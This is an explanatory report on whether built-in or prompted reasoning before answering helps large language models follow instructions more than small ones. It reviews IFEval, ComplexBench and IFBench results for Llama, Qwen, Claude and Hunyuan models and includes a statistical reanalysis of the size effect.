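# Does Thinking Before Answering Help Large Language Models Follow Instructions but Not Small Ones?

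## Thinking, instruction following and the claim about model size

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, then trained further to answer requests. Many requests include conditions, such as staying under 200 words, replying only in French or using no commas. Instruction following is the ability to meet these conditions, and a condition that can be checked is called a constraint. Many models do better at mathematics when they write out some reasoning before they answer, and developers now routinely train models to do this. It is much less clear whether this thinking also helps them follow instructions. A common suggestion is that it helps large models with complex instructions but does nothing for small models or makes them worse.

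### How a model writes, and why writing first might help

A model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. To choose the next one, it passes the request and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers, which yields a probability for every possible token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It cannot delete a token, so if it writes a comma in an answer that should have none, the comma stays.

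The numbers that steer this calculation are the model's parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. "1.7B" means 1.7 billion of them.

Each token gets one pass through the layers, so a model that must answer at once can take very few steps that depend on one another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes this limit for the transformer, the design behind most current models. The model's depth caps the number of serial steps it can take without intermediate text, but T intermediate tokens make T steps possible. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that extra tokens add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If their number grows in proportion to the input's length, they add a clear new ability, given standard conjectures about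 computational complexity.

These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They hold for any fixed depth, so they give no reason to expect the benefit of thinking to begin at a particular model size.

The text a model writes while thinking also serves as a memory. Experiments on two synthetic tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) indicate that the tokens store intermediate values much as variables do in a program. The model used had only 1.5 billion parameters. When following an instruction, a model could similarly list the constraints, sketch an answer and count its words before giving the final version.

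It is not obvious whether the extra computation or the content of the reasoning matters more. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that meaningless filler tokens can match written reasoning on certain tasks. But in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a 137B model solved 6.4% of a set of school mathematics problems when prompted to write dots before its answers, 6.5% when it answered directly, and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. The content seems to matter more for a model not trained to use filler.

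### Three things called thinking

In this report, thinking means the text a model writes before its answer to work out what to say, also called a reasoning trace. Researchers have studied three forms of it, and results for one may not hold for another.

**Step-by-step prompting**, also known as chain-of-thought prompting, puts the request for reasoning in the prompt. It works on any model, including one that was never trained to reason.

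**A built-in thinking mode** is a setting in a model trained to answer both with and without thinking first. Qwen's documentation page *Thinking* describes hybrid models that let the user turn thinking on or off for each request. Some newer products instead offer a range of effort settings. Each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has roughly five or six, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

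**A thinking-only model** always writes a trace. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. Raschka explains that its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer in mathematics or code and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of what the trace contained. This kind of reward does not teach a model to respect a word limit.

How a model is made to think also affects how clean a comparison can be. Step-by-step prompting changes the prompt as well as the behaviour, and the added sentence may distract the model from the constraints. Comparing a thinking-only model with an ordinary one involves different weights. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step prompting often lowered instruction-following scores. It also compared DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, but acknowledged that the two might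 differ because of extra training. A built-in thinking mode avoids both problems. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gave the same weights the same prompts and changed only the signal that turns thinking on. This same-weights comparison is the strongest design available for this question.

Even so, disabling thinking may not stop it completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning often still appears in the answers of hybrid models with thinking disabled. This would make the thinking and non-thinking modes more alike, so the measured difference between them may understate the effect of thinking.

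### How instruction following is scored

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of instruction following. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, so no human or model has to judge the answers. Some constraints govern the whole answer, such as a required number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others concern keywords, letter case, language, JSON format, a required closing phrase or the absence of commas.

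Suppose a prompt asks for an invitation to a street party with three constraints: use no commas, use the word "music" at least twice, and end with the exact phrase "See you on Saturday." The model opens with the line "Sure, here it is:" and then writes an invitation that has no commas, uses "music" twice and ends as required. The response fails the prompt as a whole because the comma after "Sure" breaks the first constraint, even though it meets the other two.

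Suppose we add a second prompt with one constraint, which the model meets. Instruction-level accuracy (the share of individual constraints met) is then 3 out of 4, or 75%. Prompt-level accuracy (the share of prompts with every constraint met) is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

That is strict scoring. Loose scoring forgives some packaging. The program makes eight versions of the answer: the original, plus every combination of removing the first line, the last line and markdown symbols such as asterisks. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it. Without its first line the invitation has no comma, so both accuracies rise to 100%. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method errs in the other direction as well, since cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. For GPT-4 in 2023 the four scores were:

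| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 76.89% | 79.30% |
| Instruction-level | 83.57% | 85.37% |

Li and colleagues report loose instruction-level accuracy on IFEval, while Senthil Kumar reports strict accuracy at both the prompt and instruction levels and removes the reasoning trace before scoring. These differences matter when the studies' results disagree, because a two-point drop in one is not equivalent to a two-point drop in the other.

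IFEval's constraints mostly sit side by side. ComplexBench, by Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, tests how constraints combine. Its 1,150 instructions use four structures:

- *And*: several constraints apply at once, such as a summary in bullet points and within 100 words.
- *Chain*: tasks follow in order, such as giving a painting's date, then its background, then its influence.
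- *Selection*: a condition picks the branch. If the painting shows an animal, describe it in English; otherwise, in Chinese.
- *Nested*: one structure sits inside another.

The benchmark uses 5,306 yes-or-no questions to score responses. If the model describes the Mona Lisa in English, it has taken the wrong branch, and every question that depends on that branch also fails. The final score is the share of questions answered "yes" after these failures are counted. A language model answers the open-ended questions, and fixed rules check the countable ones. Together they agreed with human judges 87.82% of the time, so these scores contain some noise that IFEval's do not. GPT-4 scored 0.881 on *And* instructions and 0.675 on those that mix *Selection* with *Chain*.

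Breaking a complex instruction into parts does not by itself make it easier to follow. In a side experiment that bears directly on thinking, Wen and colleagues split the instructions into steps by hand and gave them to GPT-3.5 one at a time. The model's score fell from 0.682 to 0.652, perhaps because errors accumulated from step to step.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, on which even some 2B models score above 80%. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, in seven categories. Tülu 3, an open 8B model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. *LIFT* (2026) describes a newer test whose prompts each carry 10 to 40 criteria. An effect of thinking measured only on IFEval may therefore reflect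 how thinking interacts with well-practised constraints rather than how it affects instruction following in general.

### Where the expectation about size came from

The expectation goes back to Wei and colleagues and to mathematics. They gave models eight example problems, either with bare answers or with worked solutions, and then posed new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the percentages solved were:

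| Model family | Parameters | Direct answer | Step by step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
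| | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often did not reach a final answer that a program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Other papers soon repeated the claim. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists step-by-step prompting among the abilities that appear only in large models, and a survey, *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), reports that below 100 billion parameters the method does not help and may do harm.

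The size threshold depended on the task from the start. PaLM gained 20 points on GSM8K at 62B, but the 8B version also gained 20 points, from 55.1 to 75.2, on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible. GPT-3 at 175B lost 6 points on a set of commonsense questions. Wei and colleagues expected the largest benefit when a problem needs several steps, the model is large, and increasing model size alone has brought little improvement. None of their benchmarks tested whether models followed constraints such as a word limit.

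This probably doesn't carry over far to current models, because the 2022 models had no training in writing reasoning traces. The 2022 threshold is also hard to apply to later experiments. The largest model in Senthil Kumar's main comparison has 32 billion parameters, so the threshold would class every model in it as small.

Two years later, the kind of task looked at least as important as model size. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

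Sprague and colleagues traced the benefit mostly to carrying out steps, such as doing sums and tracking results, and much less to having a plan. In the experiment closest to instruction following, they asked models to plan a free-form response before writing it, and showed a judge model only the response. The improvement was mild. If so, thinking might help with a constraint that requires counting but do little for a ban on commas. But they studied only prompting, and their results, like the 100B threshold, describe models from before built-in thinking became standard.

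### The claim as a formula

Two quantities make the claim testable. Both are in percentage points:

thinking effect = score with thinking on − score with thinking off

size interaction = thinking effect in the large model − thinking effect in the small model

The claim about size requires a positive interaction. It is easy to mistake something else for one, as these invented scores show:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking effect |
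|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Large model | 80 | 82 | +2 |

The large model is 20 points ahead both with and without thinking, so the interaction is zero. The table shows only that the large model follows instructions better, though someone who saw just the scores with thinking on might conclude that thinking works better in large models. Instruction following also improves with size in real models. On ComplexBench, with no request to reason first, Wen and colleagues measured 0.658 for the 7B version of Qwen1.5, 0.680 for the 14B and 0.752 for the 72B.

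A positive interaction is also not enough to support the claim as ordinarily worded, that thinking helps large models but not small ones. If thinking lowers a small model's score by 4 points and a large model's by 1, the interaction is +3, but thinking helped neither. The claim requires a positive effect in the large model and an effect of zero or less in the small one.

Thinking can also help a smaller model more than a larger one. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models that judge other models' responses to text and images against detailed criteria. In one model family where thinking can be turned on or off, it improved the 8B judge but brought no significant gain at about 30B. The result shows that the 2022 pattern can reverse, though judging against criteria differs from obeying constraints.

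Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can distort the comparison. A model that scores 92% can gain at most 8 points, while one at 60% can gain 40, so an easy benchmark tends to hide a benefit in large models. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, found almost no difference between the thinking and non-thinking modes of Gemma4-31B on tasks where it already scored near the maximum. The GSM8K figures had the opposite problem, because models that solve 3% of the problems can lose at most 3 points.

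The benchmarks are also small. One prompt accounts for about 0.18 points of prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and 0.33 points on IFBench. Testing whether the effect of thinking depends on model size combines four such scores, for a large and a small model with and without thinking, and each score has its own error. A gap of a point or two can therefore result from a handful of prompts.

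## Asking ordinary models to reason step by step first

The simplest test of the claim about size is to prompt ordinary models, meaning those not trained to write a reasoning trace, to reason step by step before answering. Wei and colleagues used this method in 2022 to find the size threshold in mathematics. But on instruction following, reasoning first lowers the score of nearly every model, including the large ones.

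Li and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind. They tested 15 models in the preprint and more than 20 in the conference version, and found consistent drops in both. The individual scores below are from the preprint.

Each model answered the prompts of IFEval and ComplexBench twice, once with only the instruction and once with a template around it. The template told the model to think step by step about the constraints, which are what the benchmarks score, then write its thinking after the label "THINK:" and its official answer after "ANSWER:". All models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and the scores have no error bars. The IFEval scores are loose instruction-level accuracy.

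| Model | Parameters | IFEval: direct → step by step | Effect | ComplexBench: direct → step by step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 49.0 → 40.7 | −8.3 | 36.0 → 26.0 | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 70.4 → 61.9 | −8.5 | 50.0 → 45.7 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 75.2 → 59.0 | −16.2 | 55.8 → 54.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 85.6 → 77.3 | −8.3 | 66.8 → 60.2 | −6.6 |
| Mixtral | 8×7B | 53.0 → 56.4 | +3.4 | 60.4 → 58.3 | −2.1 |
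| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 85.2 → 84.3 | −0.9 | 71.2 → 71.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | 86.9 → 79.5 | −7.4 | 66.9 → 62.1 | −4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 86.5 → 79.5 | −7.0 | 67.5 → 66.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not public | 90.6 → 90.2 | −0.4 | 69.8 → 67.0 | −2.8 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 use only part of their parameters for each token, so their sizes are not directly comparable with Llama's. The preprint also lists two Qwen2.5 models and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs. All four lost points on IFEval. Mixtral is the only model that gained on either benchmark, and it lost on the other.

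### Does any size pattern survive?

The four Llama models come closest to a series of increasing sizes. On IFEval, the 1B and 70B models each lose 8.3 points, so the size interaction between them is zero. The 8B model loses about twice as much, which makes its interaction with the 70B model +7.9. On ComplexBench, the 8B model's score barely changes while the 70B model loses 6.6 points, so the interaction is −5.7. One could therefore report either sign from the same table, depending on the choice of small model and benchmark. The models also differ in more than size, because they come from three releases and the 8B model belongs to the oldest.

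Even the tie between the 1B and 70B models holds only when the change is measured in percentage points. The 1B model broke 51.0% of IFEval's constraints when it answered directly and 59.3% after reasoning, while the 70B model went from 14.4% to 22.7%. Both rose by 8.3 points, but the 1B model's failures increased by about a sixth and the 70B model's by more than half, so reasoning hurt the larger model more in relative terms.

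The best evidence that size helps is DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model of known size in the table, which loses less than a point on each benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B and both Claude 3.5 models start within two points of it on IFEval but lose seven or eight, so its starting score does not explain the small loss. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet loses even less on IFEval, and Li and colleagues class it among the models tuned for reasoning. Training could therefore explain the two models' small losses as well as size could.

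These losses are small, but large models would have to improve for the claim to hold. On IFEval, scores may be too close to the maximum to show a modest benefit. That explanation is less plausible for ComplexBench, where the best direct score is 71.2 and no model improved. The prompting results support only the half of the claim that says thinking doesn't help small models.

### How reasoning rescued or spoiled single answers

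Many answers can improve even when the average score drops. Li and colleagues manually reviewed every IFEval prompt and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, focusing on cases where reasoning changed whether the answer met a constraint. They found two recurring ways that reasoning helps and two that it hurts, and they illustrate each with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reasoning helped with format and structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping an answer in quotation marks. One prompt asked the model to repeat the request and then give a name inside double angle brackets. Claude skipped the repetition when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it repeated the request, compared several candidate names and put its choice in the brackets.

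Reasoning first also helped with exact wording that goes against habit. Another prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a given sentence and nothing after it. The sentence ended in a phone number, with no full stop. When Claude answered directly, it added a full stop and failed. When it reasoned first, it noted that the number had to be the last text in the letter, and it ended the letter correctly.

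Reasoning sometimes hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a simple mechanical rule. In one example, a hotel-booking company wanted a print advertisement without commas and asked the model to begin by repeating the request above. Claude's direct answer met both constraints. With reasoning, Claude also copied the sentence asking for the repetition, which contains a comma, even though its reasoning trace had mentioned the ban on commas twice.

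In the last pattern, the model adds something meant to help that breaks a rule, such as an English explanation attached to an answer that should be only in another language. In one odd example, the prompt asked for an Italian haiku about a yacht with at least four uses of the letter n and no commas. The haiku Claude wrote after reasoning meets every constraint, but the paper reports it as breaking the comma rule. Li and colleagues explain that the commas are in the reasoning trace.

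That matters for the main scores, because they state elsewhere that they judged the answer. If the checking program sometimes read the trace as well, part of the reported harm comes from the scoring, not from how well the model followed instructions. Scores for bans on commas or capital letters would fall most. It isn't clear how often this happened, or what the program read in this case. The trace is mostly in English, so if the program had checked the full output, the Italian-only constraint should probably have failed too, but it passed.

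The case study also does little to explain the effect of model size. Its examples come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost only 0.4 points on IFEval, so their gains and losses almost cancel. They don't show why Llama 3 8B lost 16 points, and Li and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurs in small and large models. Their broader explanation is that a model attends less to the words of the constraints when it writes its answer after reasoning.

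### Smaller models on seven benchmarks

In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), Qin, Li and colleagues set out to train models to reason about instructions, and first measured what prompting alone does. They compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on seven benchmarks, using a 72B Qwen model as the judge wherever a program could not check the answer. The thinking effects, in points, were:

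| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −16.6 | −3.3 | −17.2 | −10.7 |
| CELLO | −11.7 | −1.3 | −9.7 | −14.3 |
| CFBench | −14.0 | −2.7 | −9.3 | −12.7 |
| ComplexBench | −18.0 | −2.5 | −12.6 | −8.7 |
| FB-Bench | −2.5 | −16.6 | −14.6 | −15.4 |
| FollowBench | −10.7 | −0.2 | −16.2 | −11.7 |
| InfoBench | −9.0 | −3.5 | −13.0 | −4.3 |
| Average | −11.8 | −4.3 | −13.2 | −11.1 |

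(For Llama the published average is −12.48, but the seven published scores give −13.2.)

All 28 effects of reasoning first are negative. Within the Qwen family, the 7B model clearly loses less than the 1.5B (a size interaction of +7.5). The difference would be larger without FB-Bench, which tests how a model responds to feedback on an earlier answer and accounts for more than half of the 7B model's average loss. Without that benchmark, the average effect is −13.4 for the 1.5B model and −2.2 for the 7B.

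The other two columns weaken the case that size matters. Llama and Ministral are slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B but lose about as much as the 1.5B model, so the gap between families at 7B to 8B is about as wide as the gap between Qwen's two sizes. No model in this comparison exceeds 8B, so the Qwen result shows at most that a small model can lose less than a very small one.

It doesn't hold up across laboratories either. Li and colleagues tested the same two Qwen models on the same benchmark:

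| IFEval results from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Size interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 35.9 → 31.6 (−4.3) | 63.6 → 57.7 (−5.9) | −1.6 |
| Qin and colleagues | 45.3 → 28.7 (−16.6) | 72.8 → 69.5 (−3.3) | +13.3 |

In one experiment the larger model loses slightly more, while in the other the smaller model loses five times as much as the larger one. The two groups used different prompts and different scores. Qin and colleagues report loose prompt-level accuracy, normally the harsher measure, but their scores for direct answers are about nine points higher than those of Li and colleagues. The set-ups must therefore also differ in some other way, which changes the scores by more than most of the disputed effects of thinking. With prompting, then, whether the larger or the smaller model loses more can depend on who runs the test.

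Effects are smaller on IFBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar constraints. Step-by-step prompting changed the average of the four accuracy scores by −2.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, by almost nothing for the 7B model and by +2.4 points for Ministral-8B. Ministral's loose prompt-level accuracy rose from 23.1 to 29.6, but its strict accuracy fell from 16.7 to 15.3. After reasoning, Ministral apparently put extra text or formatting around more of its otherwise correct answers, which only loose scoring allows.

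### Superficial reasoning

Qin and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call superficial reasoning. Their prompted models tended to summarize the request briefly and then answer it. The summary may leave out a constraint, which the answer then misses. They contrast this with mathematics, where a model has to work through the steps to reach the result. A model can write a plausible advertisement straight away, and its earlier training has taught it to do so.

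The length of the traces fits this account. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 80 tokens of reasoning before answers that averaged 419 tokens. The benchmark has between four and five scoring questions per instruction, which leaves about 17 tokens of reasoning for each. A model can restate a requirement in 17 tokens, but 80 tokens are too few to draft a 400-token answer and count its words.

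Better reasoning could have helped Qwen2.5-7B. Its own 80 tokens of reasoning did not supply a correct analysis of the instructions, but when Qin and colleagues gave it instructions that people had already broken down correctly, its ComplexBench score rose by 1.8 points. The improvement came from instructions with more structure. The score rose from 65.7 to 70.5 on those where a condition determines which branch to follow, but fell from 85.9 to 84.3 on simple lists of simultaneous constraints. Not every model benefits, since Wen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored three points lower with hand-split instructions.

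The brevity of the 80-token traces cannot be the whole reason for the loss, because similarly short reasoning also accompanied a gain. Qin and colleagues also tried a two-step method, in which the model first writes only its reasoning and then receives the original request again with that reasoning attached. On ComplexBench, this reasoning was 79 tokens long and the score rose by 2.1 points over a direct answer, whereas ordinary step-by-step prompting had lowered it by 2.5.

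With the two-step method, the model saw the request afresh and had only one thing to write. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, this removed about 60% or more of the loss in each of the four models, but it did not produce a gain in any of them. It also did worse in some cases. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4 with two steps, 69.5 with one and 72.8 without reasoning. Most of the damage probably came from producing the reasoning and the answer in one continuous output, and shallow reasoning probably explains why little benefit remained once this was fixed.

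A model that reasons first has to separate its reasoning from its answer with labels or tags, and ordinary models do this unreliably. Qin and colleagues found that answers often contained stray tags early in their training runs. Answers also grew longer when models reasoned first. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 332 tokens to 419 on ComplexBench, which leaves more room for the unrequested material that Li and colleagues describe. Small models are probably worse at keeping to the required format. If so, trouble with the test's format may explain part of any larger loss in a small model.

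Longer reasoning alone does not seem to help. Li and colleagues correlated the length of each reasoning trace with the change in that prompt's score. Across 13 models and both benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with no trend by model size. This is weak evidence, since a model may write more on harder prompts. But it agrees with the advertisement example, in which the trace covered the constraint and the answer still broke it.

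### Prompted thinking and trained thinking

Qin and colleagues found that most ordinary models could not benefit from step-by-step prompting. They contrast ordinary models with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which their developers trained to reason. The main limit on all the evidence above is that ordinary models were never rewarded in training for reasoning that led to a better answer, so a poor result may show only that the model has not learned to reason well.

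Li and colleagues also include some models trained to reason, but these comparisons are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval against 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, and on ComplexBench the two were practically level at 71.1 and 71.2. The 1.9-point gap on IFEval combines the effects of R1's extra training and of the thinking itself. The training could have weakened R1's instruction following even if the thinking did no harm, or the thinking could have made up for some of the damage.

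The two distilled models write a reasoning trace without being asked, so the "direct" condition already contains thinking, and the step-by-step prompt only asks for it again. Their scores are also surprisingly low. Li and colleagues give the distilled 7B model 30.9 on IFEval without the extra prompt, while Qin and colleagues give it 60.8 on a measure that normally gives lower scores. The haiku example suggests that the checker may have scored the trace along with the answer, which would produce a gap like this, but other differences in set-up could too.

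Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful comparison because it can either follow a step-by-step prompt or use its built-in thinking. Compared with answering directly, the prompt lowered its ComplexBench score by 2.8 points, and built-in thinking lowered it by 0.8. On IFEval, it scored 90.2 with either method and 90.6 when answering directly. This is only one model and the differences are small, but built-in thinking avoided most of the loss on ComplexBench, the harder benchmark. Testing whether this holds at other sizes requires comparisons that use the same weights, like Senthil Kumar's.

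## One model with thinking switched on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell less with its built-in thinking than with a step-by-step prompt, but it is a single model of unknown size. Senthil Kumar compared thinking on with thinking off in nine models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan. This is the most direct test so far, on English instructions, of the claim that thinking helps large models but not small ones. Neither family fits the claim. Thinking lowered the score of every Qwen3 model, including the largest, and raised the score of the smallest Hunyuan model.

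### What the switch changes

Before a request reaches a model, software wraps it in a template that marks where the user's text ends and the model's turn begins. When thinking is on, a Qwen3 model starts its turn by writing a reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker, then answers. When thinking is off, the template starts the model's turn with an empty pair of these markers, and the model continues as though it had already finished thinking.

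Senthil Kumar ran every IFEval prompt with thinking on and with thinking off, using greedy decoding (temperature 0). The two runs used the same weights and differed only in the thinking mode.

Comparing one model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of the switch. But differences between a 1.7B model and a 32B model may not be due to size alone, because their developers may also have trained them differently.

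### Scores by size

These are the strict scores, in percent, with the thinking effect in points:

| Model | Prompt-level effect | Off → on | Instruction-level effect | Off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.52 | 62.48 → 58.96 | −2.99 | 70.26 → 67.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.40 | 73.01 → 70.61 | −2.52 | 79.62 → 77.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.30 | 75.05 → 73.75 | −1.56 | 80.94 → 79.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.55 | 76.52 → 75.97 | −0.60 | 82.73 → 82.13 |
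| Qwen3-32B | −2.22 | 76.16 → 73.94 | −1.79 | 82.01 → 80.22 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | +1.66 | 48.06 → 49.72 | +1.20 | 58.63 → 59.83 |
| Hunyuan-4B | +3.33 | 61.37 → 64.70 | +1.20 | 71.46 → 72.66 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 0.00 | 63.40 → 63.40 | −0.12 | 71.10 → 70.98 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +1.48 | 70.98 → 72.46 | +1.80 | 77.46 → 79.26 |

Hunyuan-A13B has 80 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token.

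From 1.7B to 14B, the Qwen3 results seem to partly support the claim. The loss from thinking shrinks at every step, and the size interaction between 1.7B and 14B is +2.97 points at the prompt level. But the loss grows again at 32B, and the interaction between 1.7B and 32B is only +1.30 points. No Qwen3 model gained from thinking, and a ceiling on the scores can't explain this, since even the best model failed nearly a quarter of the prompts.

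The Hunyuan models' gains from thinking show no trend with model size. The 4B model gained the most and the 7B model gained nothing, while the smallest and largest models gained almost the same amount (an interaction of −0.18). If the claim were right, thinking would do nothing for a 1.8B model or harm it.

### How much of the pattern is noise

Thinking can change the outcome of many prompts while barely changing the average. When Senthil Kumar compared the two modes prompt by prompt, Qwen3 passed in one mode and failed in the other on 10% to 20% of prompts, and Hunyuan did so on 19% to 24%. Only these prompts contribute to the thinking effect, which is the number helped minus the number hurt, divided by 541.

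The flips also allow an estimate of how much chance alone could change the result. The counts and standard errors below were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| Model | Prompts flipped | Helped by thinking | Hurt by thinking | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.1% | 45 | 64 | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.5% | 30 | 43 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.6% | 28 | 35 | 1.5 |
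| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 26 | 29 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 25 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 24.4% | 71 | 61 | 2.1 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 21.6% | 68 | 49 | 2.0 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 23.5% | 64 | 63 | 2.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.9% | 56 | 46 | 1.9 |

(For Hunyuan, the published flip rates and scores disagree by one or two prompts.)

Qwen3-1.7B has 109 flips. If thinking made no difference on average, each flip would be as likely to help as to hurt, and the gap between the number that help and the number that hurt would typically be about √109, or 10.4. Dividing that by 541 prompts gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The same calculation for the 14B model's 55 flips gives 1.4 points.

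The two standard errors combine to √(1.9² + 1.4²), or about 2.4 points, so the 3-point difference between the models is only about 1.25 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously. This calculation treats the results as independent, even though both models answered the same prompts. If the models tended to pass and fail the same prompts, the true error would be smaller, but that tendency would have to be strong to bring the difference up to two standard errors.

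The steady improvement from 1.7B to 14B could be chance, and so could the reversal at 32B, which is less than one standard error from the 14B result. A straight line through all five Qwen3 models rises by 0.4 points for each doubling in size, with a standard error of 0.5. It would take around 1,400 prompts of this kind for a true interaction of 3 points to reach two standard errors, so IFEval is too short to settle the question for effects this small.

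The evidence that thinking hurts Qwen3 overall is stronger. No single model's loss reaches two standard errors, but across the five models thinking hurt 208 times and helped 154 times. If these cases were independent, the imbalance would be about 2.8 standard errors. They aren't fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The difference between the families is larger than any trend by size. Thinking changed scores by an average of −2.0 points in Qwen3 and +1.6 in Hunyuan. That gap of 3.6 points is nearly three standard errors, on the same generous assumption. At about 4 billion parameters, one family lost 2.4 points and the other gained 3.3. A model's family would have predicted the effect of thinking better than its size.

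Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two other random seeds. The prompt-level effects varied by at most 0.55 points, and none changed sign. But greedy decoding makes no random choices, so a new seed should change very little. The check doesn't measure how much the effect would vary with other prompts or with sampled answers.

It is also unclear how many of the flips come from thinking itself. Many answers narrowly meet or break a constraint, so almost any change to the input, such as a reworded sentence, might flip some of them. The experiment did not measure how many flips such a change would cause. Certain constraints tend to flip in the same direction, which is better evidence that thinking has real effects.

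### Planning constraints gain and precision constraints lose

Senthil Kumar looked at each of IFEval's 25 constraint types separately in the five Qwen3 models and sorted them into classes. Nine types got worse with thinking at a stable rate, and they make up the precision class:

- all capitals, all lowercase, or no commas
- quotation marks around the whole answer
- an exact closing phrase
- the request repeated word for word
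- two responses with an exact separator between them
- a postscript with the right marker
- an answer in a specified language

In most of these, one stray character or word causes a failure.

The planning class has five instruction types that improved or held steady in most model sizes: a word count, a limit on how often a letter appears, a minimum number of highlighted sections, a required number of placeholders, and a set number of paragraphs with a specified first word in one of them. Each requires the model to keep track of the whole answer. The other eleven types neither improved nor worsened consistently, and Senthil Kumar calls them neutral.

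Across all the Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints, lowered it by 8.5 points on precision constraints, and barely changed it on neutral ones (+0.6). The average loss is only about 2 points because the gains and losses partly cancel.

But this grouping is somewhat circular. Senthil Kumar chose and named the classes after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a type that happened to do badly was likely to land in the precision class, and that class's average was bound to look bad. Someone who sorted the list by meaning alone would probably have put the number of sentences, paragraphs, bullet points or keyword appearances under planning, since all of these require counting. They are in the neutral class because thinking did not reliably improve them.

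Hunyuan provides a fairer test, because Senthil Kumar fixed the classes before looking at its results. The split appeared in all four models:

| Thinking effect in Hunyuan (points) | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

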